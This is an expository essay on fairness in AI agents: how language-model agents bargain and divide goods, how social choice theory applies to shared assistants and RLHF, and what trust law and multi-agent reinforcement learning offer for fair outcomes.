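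Because the game lasts four rounds, Ana and Ben could do better still by taking turns. If each gets 27 points in alternate rounds and 2 in the others, both average 14.5, which is more than either gets when they halve the stone. The agents rarely did this. When the projects stayed the same from round to round, the higher scorer changed between consecutive rounds 16.3% of the time, and the agents alternated for all four rounds only 2.2% of the time. Some of these games involved no conflict, so turn-taking wasn't always necessary, but the agents seem to have missed a simple way to make an uneven division fair.

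The 48.8% figure doesn't show that equal splits did much worse than whatever else the agents tried, because the agents missed the best total in about 48% of rounds overall, averaged across all pairings and scenarios. That 48% includes the 15.7% of rounds in which they ordered more than the supply.

There is better evidence that agents split goods equally because they lack information. When both agents in one pair of models saw each other's projects before the talks, equal splits with a lower total fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%, and the average score rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the best possible. But the agents didn't reach the best total any more often. They were about twice as likely to stick with a poor division from the previous round, perhaps because knowing the projects made their first plan seem good enough.

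### Generous and greedy offers

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with two kinds of artificial bargainer in a three-player trading game. Each player starts with 10 chips in each of two to four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value for each other colour, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. The players take turns proposing trades, making nine proposals in total, and keep any increase in the total value of their chips.

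The researchers ran 144 games with 216 people. Each person played two games and received their gains from one of them as a bonus. The researchers then repeated the games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that tracks which values the other players might have, ruling out any that don't fit their responses, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. Each group contained only one kind of player.

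| Players | Share of the highest possible total | Typical proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Ask for more chips than they offer |
| People | 54–69% | Offer about as many chips as they ask for |
| GPT-4o | 54–69% | Offer more chips than they ask for |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Offer more chips than they ask for |

People and GPT-4o achieved similar totals in different ways. Qian and colleagues describe the people's proposals as fair because they exchanged similar numbers of chips, but an equal exchange of chips can divide the gains unequally. Suppose Ana values a blue chip at 20 cents, Ben values it at 55 cents, and both value a green chip at 50 cents. If Ana gives Ben four blue chips for four green ones, she gains $1.20 and he gains 20 cents. If she asks for only three green chips, her offer looks generous, but each of them gains 70 cents.

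The people couldn't have known this, because nobody could see anyone else's values. A one-for-one trade was a reasonable guess and easy to defend. In a survey afterwards, 112 answers described maximising profit and 56 described a collaborative strategy, but neither approach was associated with better results.

The language models' proposals were generous in value as well as in number of chips. They usually brought the proposer little gain and sometimes a loss, and they offered as many as five chips for each one requested. Other language models readily accepted, which kept trade going, but the agents often gave up chips they could have used for a better trade later. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative conversations may be one cause.

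If every agent concedes this easily, the concessions may roughly even out, but a principal could lose out if the other side's agent doesn't reciprocate. A Bayesian agent facing GPT-4o would probably take most of the gain, but the experiment didn't mix different kinds of players, so it can't show how much. The main results also give only each group's total, not how the three players shared it.

The Bayesian agents' success doesn't show that greed is generally efficient. Other players often rejected their proposals, but a Bayesian agent accepts any trade that leaves it even slightly better off. People may refuse a small gain that they think is unfair, so the same proposals could work much less well with them.

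### Dividing goods between other people

Agents' offers depend on what they expect the other side to accept, so offers are poor evidence of what a model considers fair. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested models without bargaining. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro the values that several people placed on some items and asked for the fairest division. They posed each of ten such problems 100 times to each model and compared the answers with those people gave to the same problems in a 2007 study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe.

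In one problem, three people divide three items and 5 units of money. Here they are Ana, Ben and a third person, Carla:

| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Carla | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Ana gets A, Ben gets B and Carla gets C, the items are worth 45, 40 and 45 to them. The total with the money is 135 however they divide the money, but the choice affects how fair the result is:

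| Who gets the money | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 46.7 | 41.7 | 46.7 |
| Ben | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Carla | 45 | 40 | 50 |

Splitting the money equally preserves the inequality created by the items. Giving all of it to Ben makes everyone's total equal, but Carla, who values item A at 50, then envies Ana. Giving all of it to Carla removes the envy but leaves Ben 10 points behind her.

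In the 2007 study, 55.1% of people gave the money to Ben. GPT-4o did so in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while the other two models never did. The envy-free division was chosen by 12.7% of people. Gemini proposed it in 4% of its answers, and the other three models never did. In another problem, 32.6% of people chose the only division with exactly equal values, which GPT-4o proposed once in 100 attempts and the other three models never proposed.

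Across all ten problems, the models were more likely than people to choose efficient divisions and less likely to equalise value. A follow-up test suggests an explanation other than indifference to equality. The researchers gave the models a short list of divisions to choose from, based mainly on people's most common answers. GPT-4o then chose exactly equal values more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so in more than 70% of its answers overall. Gemini and Llama still almost never did.

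GPT-4o and Claude could apparently recognise an equal division but not find one. In their explanations, the models often described giving each item in turn to whoever valued it most. This method tends to produce a high total value and sometimes avoids envy, but it equalises value only by chance. An agent that uses it in a negotiation may never propose the division it would consider fairest.

The models also changed their answers when they were among the recipients, sometimes favouring themselves and sometimes sacrificing their own share. People's answers didn't change significantly in the same position. A model's judgement as an outsider is therefore an unreliable guide to how it will treat the other side when it represents somebody.

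All four models date from 2024. Newer models are better at arithmetic and at searching through options, so they may find equal divisions more often. That would not change Gemini's and Llama's choices from the list, which required no search.

### Agents with opposing ethics

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* also asked models to divide resources among other people, but had them debate the answer. Two agents discussed how to allocate intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and surgery among eight simulated hospital patients. One agent received passages from a philosopher such as John Stuart Mill or John Rawls. The other received either no ethical guidance or instructions to favour patients by characteristics such as race, sex and wealth. The study ran 600 three-round debates with Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

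For each patient, the study counts the kinds of care they need and calculates the fraction they receive. The table gives the average score of the worst-off patient in each agent's final proposal:

| Guided agent's framework | Guided agent | Unguided opponent | Guided agent | Biased opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.504 | 0.418 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
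| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

The prioritarian framework gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and care ethics emphasises relationships and dependence.

The guided agents' proposals were better for the worst-off patient in every comparison. The prioritarian agent scored higher on this measure than the Rawlsian agent, even though the Rawlsian agent had the clearest reason to maximise it. Guided agents also scored lower against a biased opponent than against an unguided one, so the biased agents may have led them to propose worse allocations.

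These results don't test the paper's larger claim, that debate makes the joint allocation fairer. They come from two separate final proposals, and the table doesn't compare them with the agents' first proposals or with a joint allocation. In the one debate the paper sets out in full, the worst-off patient's score fell from 0.50 in the guided agent's first proposal to 0.25 by the end, and both agents allocated more of one medicine than the hospital had.

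The score also counts any amount of a treatment as meeting the need, so a patient who needs 15 units of a medicine and gets 1 scores the same as one who gets all 15. The study's Gini coefficient measures how evenly the agents divide nursing hours, so it penalises giving more hours to patients who need more nursing.

The paper uses Arrow's impossibility theorem to explain why the agents failed to settle on a fully fair allocation. But its measures compare how well different patients do, and such comparisons are enough to avoid the impossibility.

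Arrow's theorem is more relevant if the ethical frameworks are treated as the voters. A utilitarian and a Rawlsian rank the allocations differently, and they have no agreed unit for comparing how strongly they object. The theorem then shows that no method of combining their rankings can meet all of Arrow's conditions in every possible case. But it doesn't imply that a particular debate must end unfairly, and it can't explain why the agents allocated medicine that didn't exist.

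### Whose gains the studies measure

All five studies discuss fairness, but they measure different things:

| Study | What counts as fair or equal | Goods or value | Whose gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A high product of gains in an efficient deal | Value | Simulated buyers and sellers |
| Yao and colleagues | The same amount of a material | Goods | The agents themselves, in points |
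| Qian and colleagues | The same number of chips | Goods | People playing for themselves, and artificial players |
| Hosseini and Khanna | Equal value, no envy, or the most for the worst-off | Value | Hypothetical recipients |
| *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* | Six measures, including the worst-off patient's care and the spread of nursing hours | Both | Simulated patients |

The choice of measure can reverse the verdict on a plan. In the pottery studio, only T would count as optimal by the measure Yao and colleagues use, while E does best on the worst-off measure used for the hospital patients. By the standard of Liu and colleagues, none of the four plans is both efficient and fair. T has the highest total but a product of only 0.06, and the other plans' totals are too low. That standard suits deals that include a price, but it is too strict for a timetable when no money can change hands.

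Unlike in Project Deal, the agents in these five experiments didn't represent real people. AgenticPay used real product listings and taxi trips, but the researchers assigned the buyers' and sellers' preferences, so its 8% rate of efficient and fair deals isn't a forecast for actual customers. Agents for real people would probably also have difficulty finding joint gains. The simulated agents had this difficulty even though they knew exactly what each term was worth to their own side. An agent for a real person has to estimate that first, and Project Swap showed how rough those estimates can be after a short chat.

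The results for people concern people acting without agents. The bargaining game shows how strangers trade when small sums are at stake, and the 2007 answers show what people consider fair when they divide goods on paper. Neither shows what people would want from an agent bargaining with their money. Ana might think Ben should get the 5 units of money in the division problem and still expect her agent to hold out for plan T.

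## When one agent serves several principals

If Ana and Ben each have an agent, hers can hold out for plan T while his holds out for R. But an assistant they share has to book one timetable, so it needs a rule for combining what they want. A mediator between two firms, a household robot and an assistant for a whole office also need such a rule.

A developer who doesn't choose a rule for settling conflicts between principals will still build one in. An assistant that follows the most recent instruction lets the last person to speak decide. One that waits until everyone agrees favours whoever is happy with the current arrangement, and one that obeys the account holder favours whoever pays.

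### Arrow's theorem

The simplest thing a shared agent can ask each person for is a ranking. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla want their assistant to book a holiday, and they rank the options like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Camping | Cottage | Hotel |
| Ben | Cottage | Hotel | Camping |
| Carla | Hotel | Camping | Cottage |

Camping beats the cottage by two votes to one, since Ana and Carla prefer it. The cottage beats the hotel and the hotel beats camping by the same margin. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent. If the assistant held a vote between two options and then put the winner against the third, the third would always win, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides where the three of them go.

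In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that more sophisticated methods can't avoid this kind of trouble. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group, and set four conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule produces a consistent group ranking whatever rankings people submit.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
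- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. (Nash's condition of the same name is a different one.)
- *No dictator*: there is no person whose preferences the group follows whatever everyone else wants.

For any finite group of two or more people, no rule meets all four. Majority voting fails the first, as the holiday shows.

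The *Borda count*, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, fails the third. Suppose five people are choosing between camping and a cottage, and camping wins by three votes to two. The assistant then finds a second cottage next door, which everybody likes slightly less than the first. The three campers rank it last, and the other two rank it second. Camping now gets 6 points, 2 from each camper. The first cottage gets 1 point from each camper and 2 from each of the others, which makes 7, so it wins. If those two people had ranked the second cottage last, camping would have won by 8 points to 7, even though everyone's preference between camping and the first cottage would be the same.

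Arrow's theorem means that a developer can't build one formula into every shared assistant and rely on it for any set of rankings, but it doesn't rule out fair group decisions. For some decisions, majority voting never produces cycles. If an odd number of people share a thermostat, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite, the middle favourite beats every other temperature in a majority vote. An agent can also ask for more than rankings. Sen pointed out that even a rough idea of who is worse off is enough to avoid the impossibility.

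### Feedback from people who disagree

A chatbot with millions of users is also a shared agent. Developers often train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) argues that when the people giving feedback disagree, developers should turn to social choice theory, which studies how to combine conflicting preferences. RLHF works like a voting rule, although nobody designed it as one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a standard reward model with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer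 would rank answers exactly as the Borda count does.

This makes the second cottage a practical problem. Chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, and the number of copies can change the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, although somebody still has to define "close". The Borda count also tends to favour answers that everyone finds acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. That may be a reasonable way to settle disagreements, but a developer can adopt it without realising there were alternatives.

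Real reward models can do worse than the Borda count. One set of parameters produces all their scores, so they can't set each answer's score independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This violates unanimity, the least controversial of Arrow's conditions.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but maximin and the Nash criterion favour the first answer. If each person makes one comparison, the votes split evenly, just as they might if everybody were indifferent. Under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people are in the group. A developer can then optimise any welfare function.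 The time a person takes to answer may also show how strongly they feel.

Researchers measure how much welfare a method loses because of missing information by the method's *distortion*, the best possible average welfare divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. Distortion gets worse when people choose more reliably. When people sometimes pick the answer they like slightly less, their slips show that the two answers are close, but without slips a mild preference looks the same as a strong one. Halpern and colleagues report that the distortion of standard RLHF, without its usual limit on how far training can change the chatbot, grows at least in proportion to η, a measure of this reliability, and possibly as fast as η². A method called *Nash learning from human feedback* keeps distortion to about η/2, the best that any method can guarantee with one comparison per person.

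Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority vote. For the holiday, that means giving camping, the cottage and the hotel a one-third chance each, so the assistant doesn't have to break the cycle arbitrarily.

### Majorities that win every time

Randomising between the options in a cycle doesn't help a permanent minority. If one option beats all the others, Nash learning always chooses it.

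Suppose five housemates share an assistant that orders dinner. Three always want Italian food and two always want Indian. Under majority rule, all ten of their next ten dinners would be Italian. That result is hard to call fair, even though nobody could object to any single vote. A proportional rule would order six Italian dinners and four Indian ones.

Thorvald Thiele, a Danish astronomer, proposed a rule of this kind in 1895. Adapted to a series of decisions, it makes a person's vote worth 1/(k + 1) once they have had their way k times. The Italian group wins the first dinner by 3 votes to 2. Its members' votes are then worth ½ each, so the Indian group wins the second by 2 to 1.5. With ties going to the larger group, the Indian group also wins the fifth, seventh and tenth dinners, and the Italian group wins the other six.

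If each dinner a person wanted is worth one point to them, the main criteria choose different splits:

| Italian dinners | Indian dinners | Total points | Fewest points for anyone | Product of the five people's points | Criterion that chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | Highest total |
| 6 | 4 | 26 | 4 | 3,456 | Nash criterion |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 3,125 | Maximin |

RLHF can produce anything from a proportional result to one in which the majority always gets its preferred answer. Suppose a chatbot starts out giving two answers equally often, and 60% of people prefer the first. By the formula in Halpern and colleagues' survey, the odds after training favor the first answer by 1.5^β to 1, where β sets how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. If β is 1, the chatbot gives the majority's answer 60% of the time. If β is 10, it does so 98% of the time. β therefore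 determines how often the minority gets the answer it wants, though an engineer may treat it as a technical setting.

Proportional rules matter most when the same people keep losing, because otherwise the results of majority voting roughly even out. Thiele's rule also treats every decision as equally important, which is a mistake if one of the ten dinners falls on somebody's birthday. It also gives people a reason to hide what they want. A housemate who is sure that the others will choose Italian can vote for Indian and still eat the Italian dinner, without reducing the weight of their next vote.

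### Misleading a shared agent

People can also mislead an agent that infers their preferences from their behaviour instead of asking them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that does this for several people and then acts to maximise a welfare function, such as the sum of their payoffs. If the robot served only one person, that person would have every reason to teach it accurately, but when it serves several, each of them may gain by acting as if they wanted something else.

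Fickinger and colleagues show that Gibbard's result about misreporting in votes also applies to demonstrations, if people care little about the demonstrations compared with what the robot does afterwards. In a small simulated grid, they calculated how one person should behave with two different partners. The honest route was best when the partner wanted something the person also valued, but a misleading route did better when the partner wanted something the person didn't care about. This is only one example, and the calculation was approximate, but it shows that a standard method of learning from demonstrations can be manipulated.

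Lying becomes less attractive when it is expensive. In a second model, people take turns choosing and get the payoffs from their choices before the robot makes one choice of its own. Suppose a person has T turns, their best option pays R\*, and their second-best pays Δ less. If they choose something other than their favourite in a fraction 1 − γ of their turns, they lose at least (1 − γ)TΔ. The most they can gain from the robot's choice is R\*. So deception on that scale can't pay if

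T > R\* / ((1 − γ)Δ)

In the studio, Ana's best plan is worth 14 points to her and her second-best is worth 4 less. If she chooses the timetable for eight weeks before the assistant chooses for one, she loses at least 20 points by pretending in more than half of those weeks, which is more than she could gain. But people usually give an agent a short interview and then leave it to work for months. If the assistant ran the studio for a year, Ana would first have to choose the timetable for more than seven years for the same guarantee to hold.

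In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove a similar result for groups in which people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own work. Their work then reveals their preferences, and honesty is their best strategy whatever the others do. The result fits people who work alongside a robot better than people who hand it the whole job.

An agent can learn too little from people's choices even when they choose honestly. If Ana always chooses T and Ben always chooses R, the assistant never learns that N and E are good compromises. Fickinger and colleagues suggest a robot that carries out a person's choice only the first time they make it, which leads people to reveal the rest of their ranking. The robot still doesn't learn how strongly they prefer one option to the next.

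### When principals disagree about the facts

Principals may also disagree about what will happen. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give the example of a robot about to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

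Halving the cake gives them 20 each. Suppose the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each of them then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan, which is in effect a bet. An agent that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can't offer it, because its choice doesn't depend on the colour. It gives Alice the whole cake if her share of the weight is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if her share is below 1/3, and halves it in between.

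Critch and Russell prove that a shared agent is Pareto-optimal by its principals' own expectations only if, at each step, it maximises

Σ wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations) × Eⱼ[Uⱼ]

Here wⱼ is principal j's starting weight, Pⱼ(observations) is the probability that j's original beliefs assigned to what the agent has since observed, and Eⱼ[Uⱼ] is the payoff j would now expect. The better a principal predicted these observations, the more that principal's payoff counts. If all the principals have the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and cancel out, leaving Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

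For example, suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights. She thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8, and he thinks it is 0.2. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling them to add up to 1. If it stays dry, Ana's weight is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.8. Rain makes no difference to what the studio is worth to either of them, but it changes which timetable the assistant books:

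| Plan | Weighted score after rain | Weighted score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| T | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| N | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| E | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| R | 2.2 | 5.8 |

The assistant books T after rain and E otherwise. Based on their own forecasts, Ana expects 12.4 points from this arrangement and Ben expects 5. Both prefer it to plan N, which would give Ana 10 and Ben 4.

The weights can change quickly. If Ana and Ben made the same forecasts for five days running and it rained every day, her weight would be 1,024 times his. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves would always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves would fail.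 When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. On a slippery lake, its first move failed. Because the first principal had considered failure impossible, that principal's weight fell to zero and could never recover.

### Is a lost bet still fair?

After rain, Ana has 14 points and Ben has 1. One can reasonably argue that this is fair, because Ben accepted the terms and would have benefited from them if it had stayed dry. Nobody could make such arrangements if losers could cancel them afterwards.

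But Ana and Ben agreed for reasons that can't both be right. If the true chance of rain is q, Ana gets 6 + 8q points on average and Ben gets 6 − 5q. Ana does better than under N only if q is above 0.5, and Ben only if q is below 0.4, so no value of q makes the bet better than N for both. At even odds, the bet is a coin toss between T and E, which is worse than N for Ben and no better for Ana. Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". The cake bet has the same problem, since it always produces a total of 30, compared with 40 for two halves.

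Pareto optimality is usually attractive because it seems pointless to give up a gain that everyone could share. Here the gain exists only in the principals' expectations, so giving it up is much less of a loss.

The reason Ben's forecast was wrong also matters. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. But if Ana has a better forecasting service and keeps its reports to herself, she will win most of these bets. The rule then turns her advantage in information into a bigger say over everything the assistant does.

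Ben's consent therefore counts for most if he knew he was betting, had much the same information as Ana, and could lose without serious harm. It counts for little if he thought he was only letting the assistant learn from experience. An assistant can use the weather to improve its forecasts without using it to decide whose wishes matter more.

Critch and Russell hope that such arrangements will make people, companies and even rival nations more willing to share AI systems, but they note that the principals must still be willing to keep to the contract once their bets have been settled. Desai and colleagues tested how the arrangement looks to the loser. The principal who wanted goal 2 expected a good result until the agent turned away from that goal, when the principal's expected reward fell sharply. A principal in that position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

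### Agreeing on standards

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether a shared system should aim to satisfy combined preferences at all. The preferences people report may not be the ones that should decide what the system does. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. A developer might still give copyright holders a veto, because respecting them means taking their claims seriously even when they are outnumbered. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice a certain form of discrimination, averaging their judgements of harm will miss it, so it may be better to ask the people it affects.

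They also doubt that a single system could optimise everyone's preferences in practice, and think it would more likely impose its creators' values. Such a system would need an enormous amount of information and computation, and the companies able to build it answer to investors and governments.

Their alternative is *contractualist*. People with a stake in an AI system negotiate standards for its particular role, and the system follows them, much as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road. The people negotiating don't have to agree on a scale for comparing everybody's gains. The housemates, for instance, could agree that nobody should lose more than two dinners in a row, even if they never decide how much each of them enjoys Indian food.

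Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the view that an agreement is fair if everyone gains from a fair starting position. They lean towards a more demanding view, associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that a standard must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

In the studio, that test helps explain what is wrong with telling Ben that T has the highest total. The total isn't a benefit to any particular person, so Ben can ask what Ana would lose under another plan and compare it with what he loses under T. Suppose we measure each person's objection to a plan by how many more points their favourite plan would give them. The largest objection to T is Ben's, at 6 points. Ana has the largest objection to each of the other plans, at 4 points for N, 8 for E and 13 for R. By this measure, N faces the weakest objection. But if an objection is stronger when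 the person ends up with less, E does best. Contractualism rules out some bad arguments, but people still have to judge which objections are reasonable, and here they also have to compare Ana's points with Ben's.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that if people can't agree, a system could follow the standards they would have agreed to. That saves time, but predicting what Ana and Ben would have agreed to requires a theory of bargaining, and the Nash criterion and maximin give different answers. Another suggestion is that each person could use a separate system, which works well when the systems hardly affect anyone else. This doesn't help Ana and Ben much, since neither can afford a studio alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that when systems affect other people, a failure to agree can lead to conflict or exploitation.

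*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* also treats shared systems as a matter for negotiation. It argues that conflicts between principals grow as systems become more general and affect a wider range of people, so institutions have to keep managing them. The people affected need ways to contest how developers set a system's objectives and evaluate it. This usefully adds to contractualism, because people who negotiate a standard can't foresee every case, but it also makes fairness depend on who has the time and influence to complain.

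### A trustee's duty of impartiality

People have long acted for several others at once, and the law has rules for them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on agency law, in which an agent is expected to be loyal to the principal and to act under the principal's control. Control is hard to share because Ana and Ben can give opposite orders. Agency law generally allows one agent to act for both sides of a deal only if both know about it and consent.

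Trust law is a closer comparison. A trustee manages property for beneficiaries and doesn't normally take orders from them. When there are several, the trustee owes them a *duty of impartiality*. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have adopted in some form, requires the trustee to act impartially and give due regard to each beneficiary's interests. The classic example is a trust that pays its income to a widow for life and then passes the capital to the children. Bonds that pay high interest favour the widow, while shares that pay little now but grow in value favour the children. The trustee can't choose investments only to suit one side.

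A trustee can be impartial without treating beneficiaries equally. If the terms of the trust favour one beneficiary, the trustee must respect that. The trustee can also take needs into account. In *Nestle v National Westminster Bank*, an English case from 1988, the judge, Leonard Hoffmann, refused to bind trustees to a mechanical rule for preserving the capital, because he thought it would be inhuman if the widow had fallen on hard times and the heir was young and well off.

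A duty like this would bar a shared assistant from booking plan T on the grounds that Ana holds the account or sends more messages. It wouldn't clearly bar the assistant from booking T on the grounds that it has the highest total, since courts usually give trustees a good deal of discretion. A trustee can also consult the wishes of the person who set up the trust, whereas Ana and Ben would have to write the terms themselves.

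The duty also depends on someone being able to check how the trustee made a decision. Kolt warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well for AI agents, because their decisions can be hard to interpret and they operate at great speed and scale. A beneficiary can sue a trustee over a large investment, but Ben is unlikely to sue over an hour in a pottery studio, even if the assistant gives him the worse slot every week.

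## Ways to build fairness into agents, markets and rules

Ben is unlikely to sue over his studio hours, so he needs protection before the agents divide anything. Developers can train agents to aim for fair divisions, market operators can change what agents have to bargain with, and regulators can impose duties on the companies that supply the agents.

### Training agents on a fair score

Developers who train several agents to work together usually add up the agents' rewards and train all of them to raise the total. In the studio, that leads to plan T. The simplest remedy is to train the agents on a welfare function other than the sum.

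Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set three requirements for that function. It must treat everyone alike, give a higher score when somebody gains and nobody loses, and satisfy the transfer principle. One function they tested sorts the payoffs from smallest to largest and gives each a smaller weight than the one before:

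G = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, where u₁ is the smallest payoff and w₁ > w₂ > …

The experiments used weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. T then scores ½ × 1 + ¼ × 14 = 4, R scores 2.25, and N and E tie at 4.5. E wins if the first weight is more than twice the second, and T wins if it is less than 4/3 of the second, so a developer who sets the weights is choosing among the plans.

During training, each agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that turn out better than expected. To train on G, the developer multiplies each person's improvement by that person's current weight, so a point for the worst-off person counts twice as much as a point for the second worst-off.

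Training agents only to raise the group's score worked poorly, because an agent that learns from everyone's results has trouble telling which of them it caused. Zimmer and colleagues gave each agent two neural networks. The first learns only to raise the agent's own reward. The second takes as input the first network's recommendations and how well neighbouring agents are doing, and learns to raise the group's score. Agents start out using the first network and rely entirely on the second by halfway through training.

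In one test, ten Pac-Man-like characters of different sizes collected resources. Each resource made its collector bigger and faster, so early leads tended to grow. Agents with two networks collected more in total, and shared it more evenly, than agents with one network trained on the same score. In another test, nine agents each controlled the traffic lights at one junction. Agents that optimized only their own junction did worse than a fixed timetable, while the agents trained on G had the lowest waiting times.

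Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use the Nash criterion instead. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so each agent i maximises

log Vᵢ + α Σ log Vⱼ

Vᵢ is the total reward agent i expects, the sum covers all the other agents, and α, from 0 to 1, sets how altruistic the agent is. Under this formula, an extra apple counts ten times as much for an agent that expects 2 apples as for one that expects 20.

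The logarithms also make cooperation easier to sustain. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 1. According to Xu and colleagues' formula, cooperation is stable once α reaches log(6/4) / log(4/1), or about 0.29. If the players added ordinary payoffs instead, α would have to reach 0.67. The threshold is lower with logarithms because they give more weight to the cooperator's fall from 4 to 1.

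One test of the method used Clean Up, a game in which seven agents gather apples that grow only while the river is clean. Cleaning the river earns an agent nothing. With α at 1, the agents gathered about 120 apples per round, compared with about 40 for agents trained on the total. Only two of the seven agents trained on the total learned to harvest, and the group's Gini coefficient was near 0.8, out of a maximum of 0.86 for seven agents.

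The agents trained to maximise the total ended up with a third as much as those trained on the fair score, so they must have failed to find the outcome with the highest total. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that each agent was rewarded for apples picked by others, whatever it was doing itself, and so learned little about its own contribution. The fair score was easier to learn from in this game, which is useful, but it doesn't follow that agents can be fair without giving up some of the total.

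Some selfishness also helped. Of the α values compared, agents gathered the most apples at 0.7, and both the total gathered and equality were worst at 1. Xu and colleagues have no proof that the training settles on a stable outcome. They also note that seven agents put little pressure on the supply of apples, and they want to test the method under scarcity. That test matters most for principals like Ana and Ben, who can't both have what they want.

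### Paying agents to even things out

Developers can also leave the agents selfish and change what they are paid. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026), a central party collects the agents' earnings and pays them a share. Economists call that party the principal, but the agents don't represent it, so "platform" is clearer here.

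Some agents are better at the game than others, and the platform can't see which. It has to offer them all the same share at any given moment, but it can change that share during the game. The platform's score is its income minus a penalty for the variance in wealth among all parties, including itself.

Suppose the platform has 10 points and two agents have 12 and 6. Variance is lowest if the poorer agent keeps all of the next point when it earns it, and the platform takes all of it when the richer agent does. But the platform sets the share before it knows who will earn the next point, and the contracts it learned to offer were far from this ideal.

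The platform must also give some weight to its own income. If it considered only variance, it could offer terms so bad that the agents refused to work, because variance is zero when everybody has nothing.

In the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid and earn more for coins of their own colour. The last column is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means perfect equality:

| Arrangement | Total wealth | Poorest party | Equality |
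|---|---|---|---|
| No platform | 44.6 | 18.0 | 0.952 |
| Platform always pays out two thirds | 45.5 | 11.2 | 0.947 |
| Platform maximises its own income | 3.4 | −0.2 | 0.200 |
| Platform also penalises variance | 45.5 | 14.7 | 0.992 |

Tłuczek and colleagues conclude that a platform can promote equality without lowering total wealth. That is true of this game, but the first row counts only the two agents, while the others also count the platform. In the last row, the three parties share 45.5 points and the poorest has 14.7, so neither agent can average more than about 16. Without a platform, even the poorer agent averaged 18. The platform evened out the wealth partly by taking about a third of it. This may be acceptable if the agents need an employer or a government anyway, but it is a bad deal if the platform's only purpose is to make their dealings fairer.

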